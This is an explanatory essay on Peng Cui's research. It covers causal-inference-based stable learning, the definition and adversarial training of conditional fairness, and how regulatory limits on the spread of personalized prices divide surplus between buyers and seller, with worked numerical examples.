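# Peng Cui's research on conditional fairness and the regulation of personalized pricing

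## Peng Cui's case for stable, explainable and fair machine learning

Machine-learning models find patterns in past records and use them to predict outcomes in new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Peng Cui, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studies what happens to those predictions when the new cases differ from the old ones. Cui's main research programme, stable learning, aims to build models that stay accurate when the data change. It uses tools from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate the causes of an outcome from factors that are merely correlated with it. Renzhe Xu, a frequent co-author, has worked with Cui on the theory of these methods and on the economics of online platforms.

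With several colleagues, the two also wrote a pair of papers on fairness. In the first, from 2020, they define conditional fairness and train models to meet it. A decision is conditionally fair if it doesn't depend on a trait such as gender among people who are alike on the legitimate grounds for that decision. The second, *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (2022), shows who gains and who loses when a regulator limits how much a seller can vary the price of a product between customers.

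Cui treats stability, explainability and fairness as related problems based on a diagnosis of why models fail, though neither paper is mainly about stability.

### Why an accurate model can fail on new data

Much of machine learning relies on the assumption that the training data and the data a model is used on come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up with the same probabilities. But a bank's applicants and a shop's customers change from year to year. Researchers call this kind of change distribution shift, and Cui argues that ordinary training makes models fragile under it. According to the abstract of *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a 2019 ICML tutorial, the best models for a given training set "typically exploit subtle statistical relationships among features", and may therefore make more errors on data from elsewhere. A model's high score on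 the old data may depend on relationships that will not last.

In DataFunTalk's *Causal Inference Guided Stable Learning*, a summary of a talk on the same methods, an unnamed speaker attributes the fragility to how correlations arise. Two things may be correlated because one causes the other, because they share a cause (confounding), or because of how the data was collected (selection bias). Umbrellas and traffic jams, for example, go together through confounding, because rain causes both. The speaker holds that only correlations that come from causation are stable and can explain anything.

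The talk's example is a program that recognises dogs. People often photograph dogs on lawns, so grass in a picture predicts a dog, and a model that relies only on correlations will use the grass. It then does badly on a picture of a dog in the snow.

This is sound as a rule of thumb but too strong as a law. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, yet sailors have long relied on barometers because the air pressure behind both the reading and the weather works in much the same way everywhere. The effects of a cause can also vary. The Stanford economist Susan Athey notes in *Counterfactual Inference*, a set of slides from 2018, that the impact of an intervention can depend on its context. The diagnosis supports the more modest conclusion that a modeller who cannot tell which correlations will last does better to rely on causes.

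### How reweighting takes the grass out

The usual method in stable learning gives some training examples more weight than others, choosing the weights so that the examples' features are no longer correlated. It does not require anyone to mark the grass as irrelevant by hand.

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs, and the model can detect two features, a dog's muzzle and grass. The muzzle appears in every photograph of a dog and in no others.

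| Photograph | Number | Weight of each | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle and grass | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Muzzle, no grass | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Grass, no muzzle | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Neither | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |

Before weighting, grass appears in 80% of the photographs with a muzzle and 20% of those without, so the rule "grass means dog" is right 80% of the time. After weighting, grass appears in 50% of both groups and the rule does no better than chance, while the muzzle predicts the dog as well as before.

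With hundreds of features, a table like this becomes impossible to fill in. One solution, which Kun Kuang developed with Cui and others, takes each feature *j* in turn and splits the examples into those that have it and those that lack it. It then compares the weighted averages of all the other features on the two sides, and looks for weights *w* that make the total of the squared gaps small:

Σⱼ ‖ mean_w(other features | *j* present) − mean_w(other features | *j* absent) ‖²

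The idea comes from the study of treatment effects. A statistician using hospital records to learn whether a drug works cannot just compare the patients who took it with those who did not, because sicker patients may have taken it more often. The statistician can remove that difference by weighting the patients so that the two groups are equally sick on average. Stable learning applies the same method to every feature, treating each one as if it were the drug.

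The speaker in the DataFunTalk summary adds two refinements to the estimation of such effects. The first separates confounders, which affect both the treatment and the outcome, from adjustment variables, which affect only the outcome, and from irrelevant variables. Only the confounders are used to estimate the propensity score, which is the probability that a person receives the treatment. The adjustment variables help predict the outcome, which makes the estimate less noisy. The second refinement learns how much each confounder matters, whereas older methods balanced all of them equally. In tests on synthetic data and on a WeChat advertising dataset with 56 features per user, the method that separates the variables was more accurate and had lower variance than traditional propensity-score methods. The summary gives no figures for the gain.

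Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. In the table, twenty of the hundred photographs carry half the total weight. By the usual formula, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², the hundred weighted photographs are worth about 64 unweighted ones. If the set had contained no dogs off the grass, no weights could have separated the two features. The algorithm also cannot balance a feature that nobody recorded.

### From stability to explanation and fairness

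Cui and Athey made the wider case in a 2022 Perspective for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Stable learning establishes some common ground between causal inference and machine learning*. They argue that causal inference, usually presented as a way to take machine learning beyond prediction towards interventions, can also improve prediction itself where stability, explainability and fairness matter. In the abstract, they say they will discuss how stable learning relates to explainability and fairness problems, but they do not claim that a stable model is also a fair one.

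Athey's slides are bolder. Athey writes that an ideal causal model is "by definition stable, interpretable" and that many aspects of discrimination relate to the difference between correlation and causation. This was Athey's position four years before the joint article, so it isn't evidence of what Cui thinks.

If a lender's model uses only causes of default, the lender can explain a refusal with a reason that would also hold for other applicants. If the model uses a feature that only happens to correlate with default in its training data, the reason is an accident of the dataset. A similar accident can make a model unfair. If a company's personnel files cover mostly women who had just started work and men who had been there for years, a model could learn from them that women perform worse. Weighting the records to balance experience across genders would break that link.

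The argument does not apply when the discrimination happened in the world rather than in the sampling. If managers have refused for years to promote women, then being a woman did cause slower promotion in that company, and gender qualifies as an input for a model designed to use causes. The link may even be stable. Calling its use unfair requires a judgement about which causes may count, and causal inference does not supply one. Conditional fairness does allow for such a judgement, because somebody has to name the legitimate variables in advance.

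Cui's public presentation of the article kept fairness somewhat separate from stability and interpretability. Cui was the main speaker at a forum on trustworthy AI on 3 March 2022, according to the programme published by the technology outlet 机器之心 (2022). The abstract of the talk covers stability and interpretability but not fairness. Fairness was on the agenda of the round table that followed, where Cui, a law scholar from Renmin University and a medical-AI scientist from Tencent were to discuss, among other things, the legal requirements on explainable AI.

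### From prediction to decisions

DataFunTalk's *Trustworthy Intelligent Decision-Making*, a summary of another lecture, gives a fuller account of where fairness and pricing might fit. DataFunTalk again left out the speaker's name, so the lecture cannot count as a statement by Cui, but it draws heavily on research from Cui's group. The speaker presents conditional fairness, limits on personalized prices, and a reweighting method for choosing actions. This method matches the subject of a 2022 paper by Hao Zou, Cui and colleagues listed in the dblp bibliography *Peng Cui 0001*.

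Cui starts from the claim that decisions matter more than predictions. A shop can forecast next month's sales from any pattern that lasts until then, but to set a price it has to know what its customers would do at prices it has never charged them. A program can learn this by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning, but accurate simulators are hard to build. The common alternative is to fit an ordinary predictor to past records and choose the action with the best predicted result. This can lead to bad decisions because the records reflect how earlier decisions were made. If the shop gave its discounts mainly to hesitant customers, discounts will appear to go with low sales.

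Counterfactual reasoning, the first part of the framework, deals with this problem. An analyst can judge a new policy from old records by modeling the outcome directly, or by giving more weight to records in which the old policy did what the new one would do. Some of the newer methods in the lecture learn these weights, much as stable learning does. Finding the best policy is a further task. For this, the speaker puts extra weight on cases near the best intervention, presumably because a shop loses nothing by misjudging a price it would never choose.

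The speaker then discusses complex payoffs. A discount may raise sales this week without increasing customers' long-term value, so a decision-maker has to optimize both and needs a model of how consumers choose.

On predictive fairness, Cui criticizes two common standards. Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate, and equalized odds requires that the decision be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome. Cui instead proposes conditional fairness as a better compromise between fairness and accuracy. The remaining part, on regulated decisions, concerns sellers who use personalized prices to extract excessive profit. Cui proposes writing a regulator's rules, such as price caps or limits on ratios, into the payoff that the seller maximizes.

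In this framework, fairness and regulation are limits on someone who is otherwise maximizing a payoff. In the argument from discrimination and correlation, they are by-products of finding the true causes. Treating them as limits connects them less closely to stable learning but is probably more accurate, since a regulator can set and enforce a rule about how far prices may differ without any theory of what causes what.

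### Cui's work since 2022

Cui has published little on fairness since then. The dblp list of Cui's papers, which runs to autumn 2025, has no later title on personalized pricing. It includes a 2024 paper on fair decisions where the treatment of one person affects others, and a 2025 paper on algorithmic recourse, or what people could change about themselves to get a different answer from an algorithm. Another 2024 paper connects distribution shift with multicalibration, a standard from fairness research that requires predicted probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups. Xu's later papers with Cui include ones on ranking products for revenue and on competition among online content creators. Distribution shift remains Cui's main subject, and in 2025 Cui and colleagues extended this research to large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

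Few statements by Cui about large models date from 2025 and 2026, and the most recent is about a model for tabular data. In September 2026 Cui's team and the company 稳准智能 (Wenzhun Zhineng) released LimiX-2, a 400-million-parameter model. According to 凤凰网's *中国团队发布LimiX-2，结构化数据基础模型登顶国际榜单* (2026), it ranked first on three benchmarks for structured data, ahead of models from Google, SAP and Amazon. Earlier models of this type mainly predict one column chosen by the user. LimiX-2's developers train it to predict hidden parts of the table from the rest, so that it learns how all the columns depend on one another.

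Dependence of that sort is still correlation, and the team seems to recognise this. In *清华团队结构化数据基础模型LimiX-2登顶国际榜单*, the Beijing News reporter 张 (2026) gives the model's F1 scores on three tests of causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables affect which. The scores, which penalize both missed links and false ones, were 0.714, 0.862 and 0.701. But the team says the model provides a statistical basis for finding causal links in combination with causal assumptions, and does not replace those assumptions.

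Cui told 张 that the team would keep improving the model's understanding of causal relations and help AI move faster from prediction to decisions. The DataFunTalk lecture had the same ambition, but it also covered fairness and regulation. Cui is the company's chief scientist, and so has a professional interest in the programme's success. The company, founded in October 2024, has raised several hundred million yuan in two rounds of funding, according to 中金在线's *稳准智能连续完成数亿元A轮及A+轮融资 聚焦数据大模型* (2026). The previous LimiX model was typically used in industry, for tasks such as tuning production processes and predicting equipment faults, where fairness between groups of people seldom comes up.

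## How conditional fairness is defined and how a model is trained to meet it

A hypothetical university has two departments. Department A admits 80% of its applicants and department B admits 20%, whatever their gender. Out of 100 men, 80 apply to A, while out of 100 women, 20 do. The rest apply to B. The university therefore admits 68 of the men and 32 of the women, although neither department favours either gender.

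In 1973, Berkeley's graduate school admitted about 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within each department and found no significant difference. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hard to get into. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020) built their definition of conditional fairness around this case in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*.

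### The definitions

S is the sensitive attribute, here gender. Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. Ŷ is the model's decision, where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision.

Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of S. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same Y, and conditional fairness requires it only among people with the same values of the fair variables, F. The usual measure of how far a model violates demographic parity is the difference between the two groups' rates, which at the imaginary university is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

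For conditional fairness, Xu and colleagues measure violations by

ΔCF = Σ_f P(F = f) · | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, F = f) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, F = f) |

ΔCF is the gap between the groups at each value of F, averaged over the population. If F is the department, the gap is zero in both A and B, so ΔCF is 0.

A model can also satisfy demographic parity but violate conditional fairness. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, describe a lender that approves half of all men and half of all women. Within every income band it approves men 20 percentage points more often, so ΔCF is 0.2. The overall approval rates match only because the women in the example earn more.

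Because ΔCF uses absolute values, a department that favours men can't cancel out one that favours women. But it is still an average, so a department with 5% of the applicants could admit 60% of men and 20% of women and add only 0.02 to the total.

Xu and colleagues present two older standards as special cases of conditional fairness. It becomes demographic parity if F, the set of fair variables, is empty, and equalized odds if F is Y. The algebra is right in both cases, but using Y as a fair variable fits poorly with their description of fair variables as "pre-decision covariates such as users' choices". In lending, for example, Y is whether the borrower repays, which is known only after the loan is made. In their admissions example, Y is the historical admission decision, which gender may have influenced directly, so treating it as a fair variable would permit the discrimination they want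 to remove.

Xu and colleagues credit earlier work that anticipated their definition. Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders distinguished explainable from illegal discrimination in 2013. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, defined "conditional statistical parity", under which, for example, courts would detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. The 2020 paper mainly adds a way to train a model to meet the definition. Xu and colleagues object that the 2013 algorithms could greatly reduce accuracy and gave the user no way to give up some fairness to recover some of that accuracy.

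### Who chooses the fair variables

In the 2020 paper, Cui and his coauthors let decision-makers or their inspectors choose the fair variables, and they consider this flexibility an advantage. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) treats it as a danger because it gives a decision-maker "a tool to game the system", and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or law officers. For example, an employer that reserved senior job titles for men could name job title as a fair variable and pass a test of equal pay.

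Even when applicants choose their own departments, conditioning on that choice can hide unfair influences on it. Suppose that schoolteachers had steered women away from department A. If the women had applied in the same pattern as the men, and A had still admitted 80%, the university would have admitted 68 of them instead of 32. ΔCF is 0 in both cases. Bickel and colleagues cleared the admissions committee and attributed the disparity to biases in society. A comparison within departments can establish little more than that. Detecting steering requires examining the choice of department itself instead of treating it as given.

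Occupation, which Xu and colleagues use as the fair variable in one of their tests, raises the same difficulty. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *Who Should Be Generated?* when they asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, against 33% of real chief executives. They argue that the real figure can't establish whether this is too many without a separate argument, since it also reflects barriers to entry, personnel practices and discrimination. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts incomes fairly within each occupation may still reproduce the effects of whatever kept women out of the better-paid ones.

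### Does it need weaker assumptions than causal definitions?

Conditional fairness needs only the list F, while causal definitions of fairness start from a graph showing which variables influence which others and forbid some of the paths from gender to the decision. Xu and colleagues object that such graphs require strong assumptions and don't scale to data with many features.

Bhadane and colleagues give this argument some support. They compared several causal definitions on the Berkeley case and proved that, if no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the admission decision, the only way to test any of them with past records is to check whether admission is independent of sex within each department. Under that assumption, the causal definitions add nothing to the simpler one that the data could test.

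Passing the check still doesn't prove that sex had no effect on the decisions. One of their constructed models works like a committee that tosses a coin for each applicant and, within a given department, admits men on heads and women on tails. Men and women are admitted at equal rates, but each applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

Hidden factors cause more trouble. Suppose that half the men who apply to department A are strong candidates, while all the women are.

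| Committee in department A | Strong men | Weak men | Strong women | All men | All women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats equals equally | 90% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Is harder on women | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If F contains only the department, the measure gets both committees wrong.

This affects the paper's own example, in which Xu and colleagues argue that any rule based on qualifications and department is conditionally fair given department. That is true only if qualifications are independent of gender within each department. Their graph has no link between gender and qualifications, but if qualifications also influence where people apply, they can depend on gender within departments even when men and women are equally qualified overall. The statistician William Kruskal raised a similar objection to Bickel's analysis in the 1970s, with state of residence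 as the hidden factor. Adding qualifications to F solves the problem in the table, if they have been measured.

When Bhadane and colleagues allowed for hidden factors at Berkeley, they needed a different test. For each department, they calculated the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women, and kept the larger. They did the same for those who applied there and were rejected. If the two numbers add up to more than 1, the committee must have discriminated, given their other assumptions. The data from Berkeley's six largest departments never exceeded this limit in a million simulated draws, and they concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable". But the test is weak. The sum can exceed 1 only if the share of men applying to that department and the share of women applying to it add up to more than 1, so a university whose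 applicants spread widely across departments could discriminate heavily and still pass.

Conditional fairness therefore takes fewer assumptions to compute than a causal definition does, but interpreting a ΔCF of zero as the absence of discrimination requires most of the causal definition's additional assumptions.

### Training with an adversary

Conditional fairness is hard to enforce by training a separate model for each value of F. With 14 occupations, some of the models would have little data, and with a continuous variable such as income, there would be no groups to train on. Using ΔCF as a penalty has the same problem.

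The Derivable Conditional Fairness Regularizer (DCFR) uses three small neural networks. An encoder *g* turns a person's features X and group S into a list of numbers, Z. A predictor *k* computes the decision from Z alone. An adversary *h* predicts the group from Z and F. If *h* can predict the group no better than is possible from F alone, Z adds no information about the group beyond F, and every decision based on Z is conditionally fair.

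Xu and colleagues score the adversary by

Q(h) = E[ 1(S=1) · P(S=0|F) · h(Z,F) ] − E[ 1(S=0) · P(S=1|F) · h(Z,F) ]

where *h* lies between 0 and 1 and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. High guesses for people in group 1 raise the score, and high guesses for people in group 0 lower it. The weights stop the adversary from profiting from F. In department A, with 80 men and 20 women, each man has weight 0.2 and each woman 0.8, so both groups weigh 16 in total. An adversary that guesses "man" for everyone who applied to A gains nothing by it.

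The encoder and predictor minimize, and the adversary maximizes,

prediction loss + λ · Q(h)

A larger λ buys more fairness at the expense of accuracy.

The penalty at the adversary's best play has a simple form. Write p for P(S=1|Z,F) and q for P(S=1|F). Averaging over S for given Z and F turns the weights into p(1−q) − (1−p)q, which is p − q, so

Q(h) = E[ (p − q) · h(Z,F) ]

The best adversary answers 1 wherever p is above q and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty becomes the average of the positive part of p − q. For any value of F, p averages out to q, so the positive and negative parts are equally large. Each is half the total:

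penalty = ½ · E | P(S=1|Z,F) − P(S=1|F) |

This quantity is half the average amount by which learning Z changes the estimated probability that a person belongs to a given group, when F is already known. Ghassemi and colleagues derived the version that uses the positive part. They say its value depends on which group is labeled 1, but it doesn't, because the positive and negative parts have equal averages.

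Their main criticism is sound. A penalty of exactly zero guarantees conditional fairness, but a small one guarantees little, because it measures how well Z predicts the group rather than how differently the groups are treated. In the simplest case, Z is a yes or no, and the penalty at each value of F equals q(1−q) times the gap in decisions. With equal numbers of men and women, a gap of 0.40 gives a penalty of 0.10. In an occupation where 1% of the workers are women, the same gap gives a penalty of about 0.004. Since one λ covers all occupations, closing the gap in an occupation with few women does little to lower the training loss.

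### The squared loss and the training loop

Q(h) amounts to a constant C minus a weighted sum of the adversary's absolute errors. With a network whose output must stay between 0 and 1, this form made the gradients too small to learn from, so in practice Xu and colleagues square the errors. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number, so squaring never increases the amount subtracted from C, and the new penalty is always at least as large as Q(h).

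They infer that pushing down the new penalty pushes down the old one in step. An upper bound alone doesn't show that, since it can fall while the thing beneath it stays put. A little more algebra helps their case. With the best adversary, the squared version equals

C/2 + ¼ · E[ (p − q)² / (p + q − 2pq) ]

The substitute can never reach zero, but it reaches its minimum, C/2, exactly when p = q everywhere, so it has the right target. How close training gets to that target in practice depends on how good an adversary the network can find.

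For each batch of data, the program updates the encoder and predictor once with the adversary frozen, then freezes those two and updates the adversary several times (ten on the largest dataset, five on the others). After these alternating updates, it freezes the encoder and fine-tunes the predictor until accuracy on held-out data has not improved for 20 rounds. This last stage is harmless if Z has lost all extra information about the group, but otherwise the predictor can use whatever remains.

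The encoder also takes S as an input, so a company would need to know each person's group when making decisions. Ghassemi and colleagues note that one can drop this requirement, but that doing so generally reduces performance.

### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested DCFR on three datasets that fairness researchers use often.

| Dataset | Training / test cases | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute | Fair variable |
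|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 / 15,060 | Income above $50,000 | Gender | Occupation (14 values) |
| Dutch census | 27,060 / 11,595 | Prestigious occupation | Gender | Education (7 levels) |
| COMPAS | 4,321 / 1,851 | Reoffending within two years | Race | Degree of the charge (2 values) |

They varied λ from 0.1 to 20, averaged five runs at each setting, and plotted accuracy against unfairness. The baselines were a model with no fairness penalty and three earlier adversarial methods. ALFR was built for demographic parity, CFAIR aims at demographic parity and equalized odds together, and LAFTR has a version for each. When F is empty, DCFR reduces to LAFTR's version for demographic parity.

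DCFR did about as well as the specialized methods on the two older standards, and better in a few cases, such as equalized odds on Adult. It outperformed the only other method compared on conditional fairness on all three datasets. On COMPAS, both methods reached similar levels of fairness, but DCFR kept more accuracy. On Adult and the Dutch census, the two curves were close, but DCFR could reach smaller gaps, most clearly on Adult.

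The authors conclude that DCFR's advantage grows with the number of values F can take. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from three datasets that also differ in size, task and population, and they didn't vary the number of values while holding the rest fixed. They report the results only as curves, without a table of gaps or accuracies, so readers can't tell how large the advantage is.

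The researchers compared DCFR with their own adaptation of LAFTR because no existing adversarial method explicitly handled conditional fairness. The adaptation uses different weights, and its adversary doesn't receive F. Some of DCFR's lead may come simply from giving its adversary F.

DCFR's claimed advantage is that it can handle continuous fair variables, using a regression to supply the weights, but all three tests used categorical ones. Success would also be awkward to measure for a continuous variable such as income. Almost no two people in a finite sample have exactly the same income, so an auditor has to sort incomes into bands before computing a gap. The tests also involved no distribution shift, so they provide no evidence connecting the method to stable learning.

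Ghassemi and colleagues, most of them at JPMorgan, retested DCFR in 2024 on four datasets, including a sample of 5,000 people from Adult with occupation again as the fair variable. They averaged ten runs per setting. DCFR did well on law-school records under one of two measures of the gap, but elsewhere other methods combined fairness and predictive power better. Their own methods usually did best, but they had trained those methods to reduce the same gaps they then measured. One of the two measures also gives tiny occupations as much weight as huge ones, and DCFR's penalty is weakest for tiny occupations. I read the result more as confirmation of that weakness than as a general ranking.

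### Rules with an explicit tolerance

Later work has extended conditional parity from predictions to decisions and to the monitoring of running systems. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) includes it among the specifications for a monitor and again uses the department a student applies to as the legitimate factor.

In *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity*, Wenhai Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) ask who should receive a treatment or benefit when its effect varies from person to person. (Wenhai Cui, of Hong Kong Polytechnic University, is not Peng Cui.) Policymakers choose the legitimate variable and a tolerance ε, the largest difference in treatment rates they will accept between the groups at any value of that variable. The method requires no adversary. It first estimates how much each person would gain. The best rule then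 treats everyone with a positive expected gain if that keeps the difference within ε. Otherwise, it raises the gain required for treatment in the favoured group and lowers it in the other until the difference equals ε. The size of each group's change is inversely proportional to the group's size, so the smaller group's requirement changes more.

This is easier for an official to use than λ, which has no meaning outside the training program. It also protects each level of the legitimate variable separately, whereas ΔCF averages over them. The drawback is that the rule openly applies different thresholds to different groups.

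They tested it on 7,135 people from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which the state offered Medicaid by lottery. The aim was to reduce medical debt. The groups were people who had provided materials in English and people who had not, and the legitimate variable was income in three bands. With ε = 0, the average gap on test data was 0.066 and the estimated benefit was about 988 per person. With ε = 0.30, the gap rose to 0.288 and the benefit to about 993. The stricter setting appeared to reduce the benefit by only about 5, but the standard deviation of the benefit was around 60, so we can't really tell the two results apart. The gap at ε = 0 was also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.086. A rule learned from a few thousand people only approaches the exact parity guaranteed for the ideal rule.

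## How limits on the spread of prices divide the gains between buyers and seller

In *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call a seller's prices fair if no two customers' prices are too far apart, regardless of which groups the customers belong to. They also use ε for a tolerance, but here it limits prices.

### The model and the two limits

A company sells one product, has no competitors and can supply everyone. Each unit costs the same to make, and each customer wants at most one. The company knows the highest price each customer would pay, called their willingness to pay, and can charge each customer a different price. Xu (2022), in a plain-language summary of the paper, calls these circumstances "idealized". Real sellers face rivals, imperfect data and existing laws, but the simple case makes the mechanism easier to follow.

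Suppose a customer would pay up to $10 for something that costs $4 to make, and buys it for $7. The customer's gain of $3 counts towards consumer surplus, and the company's gain, also $3, towards producer surplus. Total surplus is the sum, $6. A different price would have split the $6 differently but left the total the same, so total surplus depends only on who buys.

Without regulation, the company charges each customer exactly what they are willing to pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination. Everyone willing to cover the cost buys, so total surplus is as large as it can be, and the company keeps all of it.

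Xu and colleagues measure the effects of regulation from this starting point, where consumer surplus is zero, so by this measure no rule could make buyers worse off. If the company had instead been charging everyone the same price, a rule that allowed some variation could well leave buyers with less than before.

The first rule, the difference limit, allows the highest and lowest prices to differ by at most ε. The second, the ratio limit, caps the highest markup over cost at γ times the lowest. In Xu's examples, a difference limit of $2 permits prices from $1 to $3 but not from $1 to $4, and a ratio limit of 2 permits prices from $2 to $4 but not from $2 to $5. The ratio example holds only if the product costs nothing to make. With a cost of $1, prices of $2 and $4 give markups of $1 and $3, a ratio of 3, which exceeds the limit.

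Both rules limit the spread of prices without capping their level. A company with a difference limit of $2 may charge prices from $101 to $103. It can comply by raising its lowest prices or cutting its highest ones, and in the model it generally does both.

### The seller's best response

The company sets its lowest and highest prices as far apart as the rule allows. Customers willing to pay more than the highest price pay that price, and those whose willingness to pay falls between the two prices pay exactly what they are willing to pay. The company quotes everyone else the lowest price, and they don't buy because it is more than they are willing to pay.

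It then only has to decide where to put the range. Under a difference limit, moving the whole range up by a cent brings in one more cent from every customer who pays the highest price. But the company loses the customers who were only just willing to pay the lowest price, and with each of them almost the whole of that price. If the product costs nothing to make, the best range is the one where the gain and the loss balance:

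S(highest price) = lowest price · f(lowest price)

Here S(v) is the share of customers willing to pay at least v, and f(v) is the density of customers at v. Under a ratio limit, raising the lowest price by one cent lets the seller raise the highest by γ cents, so the left-hand side becomes γ · S(highest price). Xu and colleagues show that the same analysis works with a positive cost if one subtracts the cost from every price and every willingness to pay and leaves out customers willing to pay less than the cost.

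In the simplest case, cost is zero and customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so S(v) = 1 − v and f(v) = 1. For ε = 0.6, the condition on the lowest price p becomes 1 − (p + 0.6) = p, so p = 0.2 and the highest price is 0.8. For γ = 2, it becomes 2(1 − 2p) = p, so prices run from 0.4 to 0.8. The surpluses in the table are averages over all potential customers, including those who don't buy.

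| Rule | Prices | Share who buy | Consumer surplus | Producer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference limit, ε = 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 80% | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Ratio limit, γ = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 60% | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Single price | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

One customer in five is willing to pay more than 0.8. Under the difference limit, these customers save 0.1 each on average, which gives a consumer surplus of 0.02. Another fifth are not willing to pay 0.2, so they no longer buy. Their purchases were worth 0.1 each on average, so total surplus falls by 0.02. The company loses the sum of these two amounts, 0.04.

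### Why the difference limit wastes less

Consumer surplus depends only on the highest price, and total surplus only on the lowest. In this example, tightening either limit lowers the highest price and raises the lowest, so buyers gain, the seller loses and total surplus falls. Xu and colleagues prove that the same happens for a wide class of demand, with one exception for the difference limit. At the strictest setting, ε = 0 or γ = 1, both limits require a single price for everyone.

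Both limits in the table gain buyers 0.02, but the ratio limit costs the seller much more. In this example, the seller loses exactly 2 for every 1 that buyers gain under a difference limit, however tight it is. Under a ratio limit, the seller loses 1 + γ² for every 1 that buyers gain, which is 5 when γ = 2 and 10 when γ = 3. A lenient ratio limit therefore helps buyers only a little and costs the seller several times what they gain.

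This happens because, with γ = 2, each one-cent increase in the lowest price lets the seller raise the highest by two cents, which gives the seller more incentive to raise both. To hold the highest price at 0.8, a regulator has to set the ratio so tight that the lowest price ends up at 0.4 instead of 0.2.

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the two limits give buyers the same surplus, the difference limit yields at least as much profit and total surplus as the other. The proof assumes strong regularity, which mainly requires v − S(v)/f(v) to rise with v. This quantity is the revenue a single-price seller would gain from one more customer, who is willing to pay v, minus what it would lose by lowering the price for everyone else. The condition ensures that there is only one best place to put the price range.

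They nevertheless consider the ratio limit more suitable for policy because γ means the same thing for every product. A regulator could apply γ = 2 to both soft drinks and cars, whereas a $2 limit on the price difference would be very strict for cars and would hardly restrict soft drink prices.

The ratio limit applies to markups, so the regulator would have to know what each product costs to make, which companies rarely publish. Cost cancels out of a difference between two prices, so an inspector could check a difference limit from receipts alone. A ratio of plain prices would be just as easy to check, but Xu and colleagues proved their results for markups.

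### When a tighter limit hurts buyers

The exception concerns the hazard rate, f(v)/S(v), which is the rate at which the remaining customers drop out as the price rises past v. If the hazard rate never falls as v increases, demand has a monotone hazard rate, and Xu and colleagues prove that every tightening of the difference limit helps buyers. Evenly spread demand meets this condition, as do the exponential and logistic distributions, which are also common models of demand.

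Demand may not meet this requirement when a few customers would pay far more than the rest. One of the paper's simulations uses S(v) = (1 + v)⁻², so a quarter of customers would pay at least 1 and one in a hundred would pay at least 9. The hazard rate is 2/(1 + v), which falls as the price rises because customers still willing to buy at a high price tend to be willing to pay much more. Solving the seller's condition for this curve gives the following results.

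| Difference limit ε | Prices | Consumer surplus | Producer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.964 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 to 0.91 | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.946 |
| 0.34 | 0.50 to 0.84 | 0.544 | 0.345 | 0.889 |
| 0 (single price) | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

Consumer surplus peaks at about 0.544 when ε is near 0.34 and then falls back to 0.500 because of how the seller sets the lowest price. Raising the lowest price p slightly costs the seller p · f(p) in lost sales. This loss grows until p reaches 0.5 and then shrinks, because so few customers are left near that price. Once a tighter limit has pushed the lowest price past 0.5, the seller loses little revenue by giving up the customers there and moves the whole range upwards.

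Tightening the limit from ε = 0.34 to a single price helps nobody in this example. Everyone who still buys pays 1 instead of 0.84, and the seller's profit falls from 0.345 to 0.250.

Xu and colleagues prove that tightening the limit ε on the spread of prices helps buyers as long as ε is more than twice the lowest price, which here means down to about 0.61. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Buyers keep gaining until ε reaches 0.34, so a regulator who stopped at 0.61 would deny them part of the possible gain.

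The ratio limit has no such reversal under strong regularity, so a regulator who doesn't know the shape of demand can predict its effect more easily. In this example, though, it can never give buyers more than the 0.500 they get from a single price, while a moderate difference limit gives them more.

### Coke, cake, vaccines and car loans

For a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues took demand from four datasets. Two came from an earlier experiment in Kiel, Germany, which measured what people would pay for a can of Coke on a public beach and a piece of pound cake on a commuter ferry. The third was a Swedish survey about vaccination against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection. The fourth recorded 208,085 car loan applications to an online lender in the United States. The researchers defined the price of a loan as the present value of the repayments minus the amount lent.

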